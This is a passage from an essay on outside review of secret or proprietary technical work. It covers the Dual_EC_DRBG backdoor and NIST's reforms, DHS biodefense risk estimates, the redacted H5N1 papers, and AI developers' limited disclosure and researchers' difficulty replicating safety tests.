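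The specification fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If *s* is the generator's current state, then, leaving out some details,

output = *x*(*sQ*) and next state = *x*(*sP*)

where *x* means the point's first coordinate. Other people may see the output, because secure web connections send some random numbers openly. They can reconstruct the point *sQ* from its coordinate, but they still cannot work out *s*.

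The person who chose the two points may be in a better position. That person could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the output point by *d* then gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

which reveals the next state. One output is therefore nearly enough to predict all the later ones. The generator does discard 16 bits of each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities, just as with Clipper's checksum.

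Nobody can tell from the points whether their creator kept *d*. That makes them harder to judge than the DES tables, which anyone can compare with IBM's published rules. The remedy is to derive the points openly, for instance by scrambling a published phrase, so that nobody knows *d*. The full specification of Dual_EC_DRBG was public, but it did not explain where *Q* came from.

### Warnings before and after adoption

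*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs what happened inside the standards bodies from emails and drafts, most of which became public after 2013. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the designers could have generated *Q* openly, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

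Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. In an internal draft, he had marked the security of this kind of generator as "the limit of my competence" and asked colleagues, including "one of the NSA guys", to check his text.

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the back door by January 2005, and the company applied for a patent on both using it and avoiding it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the American standards committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that existing devices using them should be eligible for certification, and that it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own.

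NIST added instructions for generating new points but recommended against doing so. It also refused to certify products that used new points, so companies that wanted certification had to use the NSA's.

Academics meanwhile found a different fault. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, told NIST that the generator's output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. The obvious remedy was to discard many more bits of each output, which would also have closed the back door, but NIST adopted the standard in June without this change.

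Shumow and Ferguson brought the possible back door to wide attention in August 2007, when they presented *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a cryptography conference. They substituted a *Q* whose secret number they knew and predicted the generator's output. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. They recommended a fresh random *Q* for each use of the generator.

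That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances" (Schneier 2007, *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*). NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers. This wrongly put the burden of proof on outsiders. They had shown what the missing information could conceal, and only the NSA could have supplied it. NIST could have ended the uncertainty by replacing *Q* with a point derived in public.

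### The disclosures of 2013

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's software libraries. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used the generator, but NIST listed dozens of commercial products that included it.

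Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He also challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the secrets "in real life", and claimed no one had done it.

Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several colleagues had in fact posted such a demonstration the month before. They replaced the points in commercial software with their own and broke into encrypted web connections. The attack took a small research cluster a few seconds for one RSA library, about an hour for another, and up to three hours for Microsoft's. George also does not explain the payment to RSA or why Johnson was not allowed to discuss generating *Q* openly.

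No one outside the NSA has produced *d* for the original points, so the evidence of intent, though strong, remains documentary and circumstantial. The design was unacceptable for users even if the agency had discarded *d*, because they could not have known that it had.

### The outside review of NIST

In autumn 2013, NIST told people to stop using the generator and began a review of how it made cryptographic standards. In April 2014 its advisory committee recruited seven outside experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer. They held two teleconferences and a full day of meetings with NIST staff, and submitted their assessments in June. Federal rules on advisory committees barred them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and NIST published these with the committee's recommendations (NIST, 2014). Readers could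 therefore compare the experts' views, which they could not do with the public summary of JASON's plutonium review.

The committee praised NIST for answering questions openly and concluded that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith. Its experts had found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses". The committee recommended that NIST hire more specialists, hold open competitions where appropriate, and become able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The experts' remit did not cover the NSA's procedures, so they could explain why NIST had accepted the generator but not why the NSA had offered it.

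Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, said more bluntly that people had identified both the bias and the possible back door while the standard was being written, and that the changes made in response were inadequate. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. The editing committee was insular, and one of its members championed the generator. NIST had also named the standard's NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, which made it hard for readers to see how involved the NSA was.

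NIST promised to list all co-authors in future, answer every public comment in public and require open analysis of any algorithm from the NSA. Kelsey welcomed these changes but thought "mostly they're not enough" to prevent another such case. He put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. The agency removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft guidance in April 2014, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported. It removed the algorithm from the final standard in 2015, nearly eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

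### The open competition

NIST had already run the kind of competition its advisers recommended. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs for a successor to DES. Each team had to publish its cipher in full, explain its design choices and analyse how well it would resist known attacks. Fifteen candidates qualified in 1998. The designers and other cryptographers then attacked the candidates in papers and at public conferences, and found serious weaknesses in several.

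NIST narrowed the candidates to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report explaining why. It issued the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001.

The competition gave experts a motive that the Skipjack panel lacked, because a team that broke a rival's cipher improved its own chances and gained a publication. The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore had similarly encouraged physicists to examine each other's measurements. The designers also had little room to hide anything. Rijndael, like DES, has a substitution table, but anyone can recalculate all 256 of its entries from a published formula. Critics of Dual_EC_DRBG had wanted the same kind of explanation for *Q*.

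A decade later, Blaze mentioned the possibility that AES was part of a government conspiracy, but thought it much more likely that police wiretaps succeeded because investigators usually get the text or the keys from a computer at one end of the conversation. He could not rule out a hidden weakness. An open competition can't either, but it makes one harder to insert and gives many more people a chance to notice it.

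### The case against relying on open review

The competition took more than four years, whereas the Skipjack panel took a little over five weeks. The delay left DES as the federal standard while private groups were breaking it in days and then hours. An agency that needs a cipher urgently, or needs to keep its techniques from foreign governments, cannot always wait for academics. A closed team may also be able to put more work into a single design. Few university groups could assign dozens of people to attack one cipher, as the NSA says it did with Skipjack.

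Open review also misses flaws. In its report on the AES finalists, NIST assumed that looking up values in a table would not leak information through timing. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key by measuring a server's response times, which varied because some lookups take longer than others. Years of public scrutiny had not prevented this mistake about how the cipher would behave on real computers, although its mathematics was sound. Bernstein could at least identify the mistaken assumption because NIST had published it.

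Published criticism can be wrong too. In the months after Skipjack's release, a second group of researchers announced attacks on shortened versions of the cipher. Louis Granboulan found a problem in several of these attacks in 2001. Biham and colleagues marked the same ones as not working in their own comparison of attacks.

Publishing a document does not guarantee that anyone will read it. Certicom's patent application, which clearly explained the Dual_EC_DRBG back door, appeared online in July 2006 but went largely unnoticed until December 2013. One certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library whose code anyone can inspect, failed its own self-test whenever a user enabled Dual_EC_DRBG. Apparently nobody had reported this, probably because nobody was using the generator in that version. Kelsey said that even the "public review" of the parallel American standard had been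 "not very public". Bernstein and colleagues note that copies of such standards cost enough to discourage outsiders from evaluating them.

Dual_EC_DRBG is nonetheless weak evidence against outside scrutiny. Cryptographers found the bias and the possible back door before NIST adopted the standard, even though they did not know where *Q* came from. NIST kept the generator because it trusted the NSA's advice and had too few specialists to challenge it.

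## 2001 to 2014: biodefense risk estimates and redacted papers

The US government had to estimate the risks of germ attacks and laboratory virus leaks by calculation, because nobody could stage these events to measure how often they would happen, whereas anyone with a computer can test a published cipher by attacking it. The work became urgent after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and news organisations in autumn 2001. Critics could check the estimates only if officials showed them the calculations, and officials shared some much more openly than others.

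### A model of bioterrorism

In April 2004 President Bush ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. The Department of Homeland Security hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, and completed the first assessment in 2006. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) note in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the department classified the assessment as Secret and later declassified parts for an outside review. The National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academies, organised the review at the department's request. The review committee, led by Gregory Parnell, a professor of systems engineering at West Point, first met in August 2006.

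Battelle's analysts had built an event tree, which engineers use to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. At each stage, the tree branches into the possible next events, each with a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists 17 stages, from how often terrorists would attempt an attack to whether the authorities would detect it. Four possible attack frequencies, eight kinds of target and 28 agents (germs or toxins) give 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 paths after only three stages. The analysts therefore ran a separate tree for each agent, and the largest still had 192,928 scenarios.

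Experts, most of them from Battelle, supplied the probabilities. The analysts also estimated how many people would die in each scenario, and calculated

risk from an agent = sum over its scenarios of (probability × expected deaths)

A typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 50,000, it would add 0.000005 expected deaths to the total. The department wanted to use the main result, a ranking of the 28 agents, to find gaps in the country's defenses.

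### What the reviewers found

The committee objected mainly that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, even though attackers can look at the country's defenses and pick whatever those defenses do not cover. Experts had fixed in advance the chance that terrorists would choose each agent. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model's estimate of expected deaths would rise, but the chance of anyone choosing that agent would stay the same.

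Parnell and four other committee members illustrated this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and of weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is a little unfair, because an unlikely event can still happen, but it shows how a long chain of low estimates can make a serious threat look negligible.

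The reviewers also found a mistake in the calculation of repeated attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once and keeps attacking until it fails, and each further attack succeeds with probability λ. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ).

| Who proposed it | Formula | Result if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle, in the 2006 assessment | 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² | 1.25 |
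| Battelle, in a later correction | 1 + λ/(1 − λ)² | 91 |
| The committee | 1/(1 − λ) | 10 |

Committee members pointed out the first error on a visit to Battelle in October 2006. If attackers never fail (λ = 1), the number of attacks should be infinite, but the formula gives 1.25. The corrected formula gave numbers that were too high. Expected deaths are multiplied by the number of attacks, so these errors could matter a great deal, but the committee chose λ = 0.9 only as an illustration. At λ = 0.1, Battelle's original formula gives 1.08 and the right answer is 1.11, a difference that would hardly matter.

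The committee also asked for an outside opinion from Alan Washburn, a retired professor of operations research at the Naval Postgraduate School. He, too, thought the repeated-attack formula was wrong, and he had trouble working out from the documents what the analysts had done. Washburn (2008) wrote in *Review of BTRA Modeling* that if he were refereeing the work for a journal, he would first send it back and ask for mathematics "instead of just English". He nonetheless called the assessment a remarkable accomplishment given the size of the task and the time available.

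### The missing number

The department divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28 agents and reported only the resulting fractions, without the total. If there were only two agents, expected deaths of 300 and 100 would appear as 0.75 and 0.25, and so would expected deaths of 3 and 1.

As an example of what this concealed, the committee noted that if the United States cut deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. Without the total, the committee could not reproduce any result or check its accuracy by other means. Security does not explain the omission, because the results were classified either way and the committee was reading a classified report. The committee guessed that the omission was a well-meant attempt to soften the "stark nature" of the estimates.

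The committee unanimously called for an improved assessment. It advised the department not to base decisions on the existing one until it had corrected the faults, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive threats.

### The department's reply

The Department of Homeland Security received the committee's draft in January 2008 for a security review. Under the department's rules, the people who had produced the technical material were the first to check the draft for secrets, so the criticised analysts saw the criticism before the public did. They sent back a rebuttal along with the security findings, in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). The committee's report came out that September. It is unclear how much of the eight months was spent on the argument, but a sponsor that controls the release of a critical report has an advantage in any dispute about it.

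Some of the department's objections were good. The committee had criticised a model of how disease spreads that, according to the department, was a proposal for the 2008 assessment. In 2006 the department had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. It also alleged that the chapter borrowed without credit from an email by a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard most of one briefing, and the passages it set side by side are very similar. The final report kept the recommendation.

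The department also questioned the committee's preferred alternative, a decision model that Parnell had been presenting at conferences. In this model, terrorists choose whatever will do the most harm. The department replied that terrorists often wouldn't know what would do the most harm, since even the government's models could not always predict it. It added that a simpler analysis in the 2006 report had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking, and that the committee had barely mentioned that analysis.

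The department's defense of omitting the total was weaker. It said that it had explained the method, that White House staff wanted relative risks, and that removing the division by the total would take the "push of a button". But explaining the method did not tell readers what the total was, and if the department could supply it that easily, it could have given it to the reviewers.

The Department of Homeland Security admitted one mathematical mistake and said it had shown the committee in April 2006 that the mistake did not affect the results. That date must be wrong, because the committee did not meet until August. Any reader can check the algebra and see that the committee was right, but only someone with access to the classified assessment can tell whether the error changed the ranking. In its public response, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department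 promised to adopt the committee's "credible, substantiated" suggestions. Parnell and his colleagues wrote that nothing in the updated 2008 assessment would have changed their findings.

### The laboratory in Kansas

Reviewers could see much more when the department estimated the risk from one of its own laboratories. In January 2009 it chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory to study dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very easily among cattle and pigs. The United States had been free of foot-and-mouth since 1929 and had not allowed mainland research on it since 1937. The existing laboratory was on an island off New York, whereas the Kansas site is in the middle of cattle country.

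Congress's auditors found faults in the department's risk analysis. Congress then barred the department from spending money on construction until it had assessed the risk at the site and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment. That condition gave the reviewers unusual influence. They read the work plan before the modelling began and persuaded the department to consider escape routes other than the air, including waste and contaminated objects. When the contractors finished in June 2010, the reviewers questioned them in person and then sent more questions.

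The department's report estimated the risk from different kinds of release but did not combine them. The reviewers did, and found a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside during the laboratory's 50-year life. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* put the cost of such an outbreak at $9 billion to $50 billion. A risk of about 2.4% a year becomes 70% over 50 years, so a yearly risk that sounds tolerable can make an escape more likely than not.

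The committee calculated the 70% by working out what the department's figures implied if they were right, though it doubted some of them. The committee's terms of reference did not let it make its own estimate of the danger. Newspapers such as the Lawrence Journal-World (2010) soon reported the result to the people who would live near the laboratory.

Congress ordered a second assessment. In 2012 the department put the chance of an escape at 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. That yearly risk was about 1,100 times lower than the first figures had implied. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) accepted that better building plans might explain some of the drop, and found the plans sound. It praised the department for using more conventional methods but concluded that the new estimate was too low.

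One reason was human error. In 2010, both the department and the reviewers had considered it the most likely cause of an escape. The new assessment used very low error rates that did not seem to come from published studies or experience. For at least one escape route, the analysts assumed that staff in Kansas would make several times fewer mistakes than people with similar skills in similar laboratories.

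The analysts had also assumed that failures were independent. Suppose two safety systems each fail once in a thousand days. If the failures are unrelated, both systems will fail on the same day once in a million days, but if a power cut disables both, they could fail together once in a thousand days. The committee found that ignoring such connections could seriously understate the total risk.

Optimistic guesses compound in this kind of calculation because the analyst multiplies them together. The department rated earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times likelier to cause an escape than the laboratory's ordinary operations, so by its figures the risk from ordinary operations was about one in a million a year. If three of the numbers in that calculation were each ten times too low, the true risk would be one in a thousand a year, or about 5% over 50 years. The committee warned that several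 small biases in a row could shift the result by many orders of magnitude, though it did not claim to have found exactly three such errors.

Some of the errors made the laboratory look more dangerous than it was. For earthquakes, the analysts had used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building, which made the estimated hazard perhaps 20 times too high. They had also ignored the strength of the design. The reviewers' overall judgement is more credible because they reported these errors too, rather than looking only for reasons to raise the estimate.

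The reviewers still could not verify many of the results, because the department had presented its data and methods poorly. The economic analysis did not contain enough information to replicate it. Few comparable laboratories exist, so the reviewers had little experience to check either estimate against. They could still object, because they had the separate risks and many of the assumptions behind them. If the department had reported each route only as a share of the total, as it had with the 28 agents, they could not have calculated the 70%.

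### The FBI's anthrax evidence

The FBI had to defend its scientific work on the anthrax letters, which made 22 people ill, five of whom died. It had concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no defense lawyer cross-examined the FBI's experts. The FBI asked the National Academies to review its scientific methods, and the National Research Council published its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* in 2011.

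The committee confirmed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly. It also agreed with the FBI that there was no evidence for some outsiders' suspicion that someone had added silicon to the spores to make them more dangerous. But it could not conclude definitively where the anthrax came from based on the scientific evidence alone, according to the announcement *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*.

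The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care by comparing rare genetic variants. The review committee found the similarities consistent with this, but said investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately in another batch. KPBS (2011) reported that the science was not enough to prove that Ivins was the culprit, but the committee took no position on his guilt and did not assess the ordinary detective work that made up much of the case against him.

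Late in its work, the committee learned that the government also had classified material on the case, including tests of samples from an overseas site. It published its report without fully reviewing this material and recommended that someone do so. The committee had been asking whether the anthrax could have come from somewhere else, and it had not known about evidence that bore directly on that question. The overseas tests may have led nowhere, and the late disclosure does not show that the FBI had accused the wrong man. Readers could not judge how much the evidence mattered because it was still secret.

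### The bird flu papers

Later in 2011, scientists and officials faced a harder problem with two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus University in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

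In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that "could enable replication of the experiments" by people who meant harm. The National Academies later reprinted the statement. The government passed the board's advice on to the authors and editors but could not make them follow it. Under Directive 189, the normal way to restrict federally funded basic research was to classify it, and nobody had classified this work.

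The board's decision was meant to prevent replication, whereas in the fallout and weapons disputes the loss of replication had been a side effect of secrecy. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, defended the decision in *The NSABB Recommendations* (Keim, 2012). After hearing from experts in influenza and public health, the board had judged that the possible harm from the research outweighed its benefits. Caution was also a good argument for withholding the details, since the journals could publish them later but could never take them back.

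Opponents replied that health officials needed the details to watch for the same changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check whether the results were right and how far findings in ferrets applied to people. They also argued that redaction might not stop a capable laboratory, because the published conclusions would show that the experiment had worked. This last argument is weaker than the others, because redaction was meant to make the work harder, and knowing that something is possible does not tell an unskilled person how to do it.

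### Full text for vetted scientists

The board wanted the government to give the details only to responsible scientists who needed them, and the government began to set up a system for doing so. This compromise was attractive in principle because selected laboratories could still have checked the results and looked for the mutations. It would have resembled cleared-only review, but with scientists in many countries and without classification.

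The plan failed within about two months. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization to discuss the two studies concluded that nobody could create such a system quickly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that one obstacle was export law in the United States and the Netherlands. American export rules generally do not cover openly published research, but they can cover technical information sent privately to a foreigner. A scientist might therefore have been free to publish the full method but have needed a licence to send it to one flu laboratory in Asia. Dutch officials were stricter and required Fouchier to get an export licence even to publish.

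Limiting access would also have been difficult in practice. Someone would have had to decide which scientists were trustworthy, and countries whose laboratories did not qualify would have had reason to complain, especially if they had supplied virus samples. Each additional reader would also have made a leak more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) listed limited access among the options for Congress, along with prepublication review and export control.

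The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. Because vetted access was unavailable, it now had to choose in practice between full publication and keeping the details from nearly everyone who could use them. The board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

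The authors had since clarified some important points. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, which many people had not understood from early reports. The government had also just introduced a policy for reviewing risky research earlier, which let agencies classify the work, withdraw its funding or ask researchers to redact their results voluntarily. Keim said the policy had affected his view of the two papers, because he had always worried about what would follow them. "What's the next experiment? We're going to be watching that," he said in National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

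Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted to publish only Kawaoka's paper. He complained to the National Institutes of Health about how the board had reached its decision, as The Scientist reported in *Flu Review Criticized*. He wrote in his letter that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP News, which belongs to a research centre he directs. His criticism had some merit, since the board was still asking the government to set up controlled access to sensitive research "expeditiously".

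Both papers appeared in full in the spring and summer of 2012. Other scientists could then examine the methods and try to repeat the experiments, though in theory anyone else with the skill and equipment could too. The new policy gave researchers earlier warning of objections, but it did not create a way to share redacted results with the people who needed them. In October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments of this kind while it worked out how to assess their risks.

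## 2019 to 2026: company confidentiality and the replication of AI safety results

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a model that had learned from about eight million web pages to continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI faced much the same question as the editors of the bird flu papers, and it had no government board to advise it. It published a paper on its method and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

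### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let some outside researchers study the model. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, so the final release seemed to add little danger. In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

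By then outsiders had a full-sized model of their own, which Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, had published in August. They trained it by following OpenAI's paper, using web pages they had collected themselves, and put the cost of the computing at about $50,000. Their work replicated OpenAI's result and showed that withholding the model could delay a determined imitator by only about six months. OpenAI still had some reason for caution, because nobody knew in February what people would do with GPT-2, and the company regarded withholding it partly as practice for more dangerous models.

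Replication became much harder with GPT-4. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report gave the model's exam results and described safety tests, but left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

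Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, about 2,000 times the Brown graduates' estimate for their model. Hardly anyone could spend that much to check another company's result. Outsiders who doubted a claim about GPT-4 had to test it on OpenAI's servers and under its rules.

### What developers disclose

Since 2023 a group of university researchers has graded the main AI developers on what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including the size of the training data and whistleblower protections.

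| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Share of companies approached that submitted a report | Not asked | 74% | 30% |

The fall in the average overstates how much less companies are disclosing. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The list of companies also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on what the two companies had already published.

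Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy its training used and the carbon it emitted, but in 2025 it did not. The drop in participation doesn't depend on the choice of indicators either. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stricter marking alone probably doesn't explain so large a fall, since Google lost six points and Amazon two under the same changes.

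The safety results are worse than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of their models' risks at the time of release. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat its risk tests, and no company released them for tests of its safeguards. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason, since good capability scores attract customers while bad risk results may lead to lawsuits.

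IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million in total, so it had less to lose by disclosing than companies whose models cost far more. Among the developers in the index, those whose models probably took the most computing power to train also disclosed the least about that computing power.

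Security does not explain all of this silence. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other things. (A high score, in any case, means that a company has disclosed something, not that what it disclosed is true or reassuring.)

Companies' promises about safety are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria came partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their standards. A more serious problem is that many of the policies say a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as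 appropriate", so an outsider can never show that the company has broken its promise.

### Repeating a safety test from outside

Suppose a university group wants to replicate a developer's finding that its model gives no useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. The model may no longer be available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a code-writing model that many academic papers depended on, and kept it open to researchers only after they protested. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index had not published a protocol for naming and retiring versions, so a researcher may not know that the model has changed since the original test.

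The group may also be testing a different version from the one in the developer's report. OpenAI tested early versions of GPT-4 that lacked some of the final safeguards and that customers could not use. Conversely, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that examined GPT-4 before its release, never had access to the final version. A customer who sees a refusal cannot easily tell what caused it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the website may have cut the answer off. The cause matters for safety because a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter or the website.

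If a developer keeps its test items private, a group trying to replicate its result must write new ones. A different result could then mean that the developer was wrong or just that the new items were easier. Private items protect against memorization, but readers still need to know whether the model saw similar material in training, and none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

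Companies can also make a result look quite different by choosing how many times to run a test and which runs to count. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a tester who counts the best of ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording a success. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know which method the developer used cannot compare the developer's figure with a new result.

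Finally, the group may be breaking the developer's rules. Researchers have to ask a model for help with an attack to find out whether it will give it, and most companies' terms of service forbid such requests. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it uses automated systems to look for possible policy violations. These systems receive much the same questions from researchers as from criminals.

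A paper by Longpre and colleagues reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers during work in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, after he showed that the generator could reproduce copyrighted film images. He had to spend hundreds of dollars on new accounts. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The paper's other evidence comes mostly from its authors' experience and conversations with colleagues, and they withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity. The paper establishes that suspensions happened but not how often.

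Account suspensions probably do more harm by discouraging research than by stopping it. A researcher who loses an account loses it for every project, so some choose milder tests or share worrying results only with friends. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run on their own machines without anyone watching. This was sensible for each of them, but it drew attention away from some of the most widely used systems.

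### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their released models in good faith. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue them for breaking its terms of service, or under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copy protection. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would give them an independent, transparent appeal if it did.

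In return, researchers would have to respect users' privacy, avoid damaging the system, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that right in their existing rules, which gave researchers little assurance of protection if their findings might embarrass the company.

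Companies can reasonably object that they cannot tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for them, or that companies could suspend accounts first and let an independent reviewer reinstate people afterwards. The legal promise would not help criminals much, since it would cover only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. It would also not change criminal law, which makes producing some kinds of images an offence whatever the purpose.

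Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the authors still thought the scope was unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that many companies' policies discouraged outside testing.

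In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs schemes in which firms invite outsiders to report flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Firms that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no leading AI developer among the adopters, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but asks them to agree the timing with the company.

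In March 2026, OpenAI launched a safety bug bounty that accepts reports of safety problems other than conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). This is useful, but bounties reward finding a failure, and one failure is little evidence of how often a model fails. A researcher who repeated a company's test 500 times and got the same result would have done valuable work but would have no bug to report.

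A complete safe harbor would guarantee researchers an account, but they would still lack access to withdrawn model versions, private test items and models without safeguards.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Some of the best evidence for the value of checking comes from benchmarks that developers and commentators had relied on for months or years. These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but many safety claims depend on knowing what a model can do.

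Four measures of AI ability needed corrections in 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a repair, which software then tests. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a harder test of the same kind. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute. METR, a non-profit testing group, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

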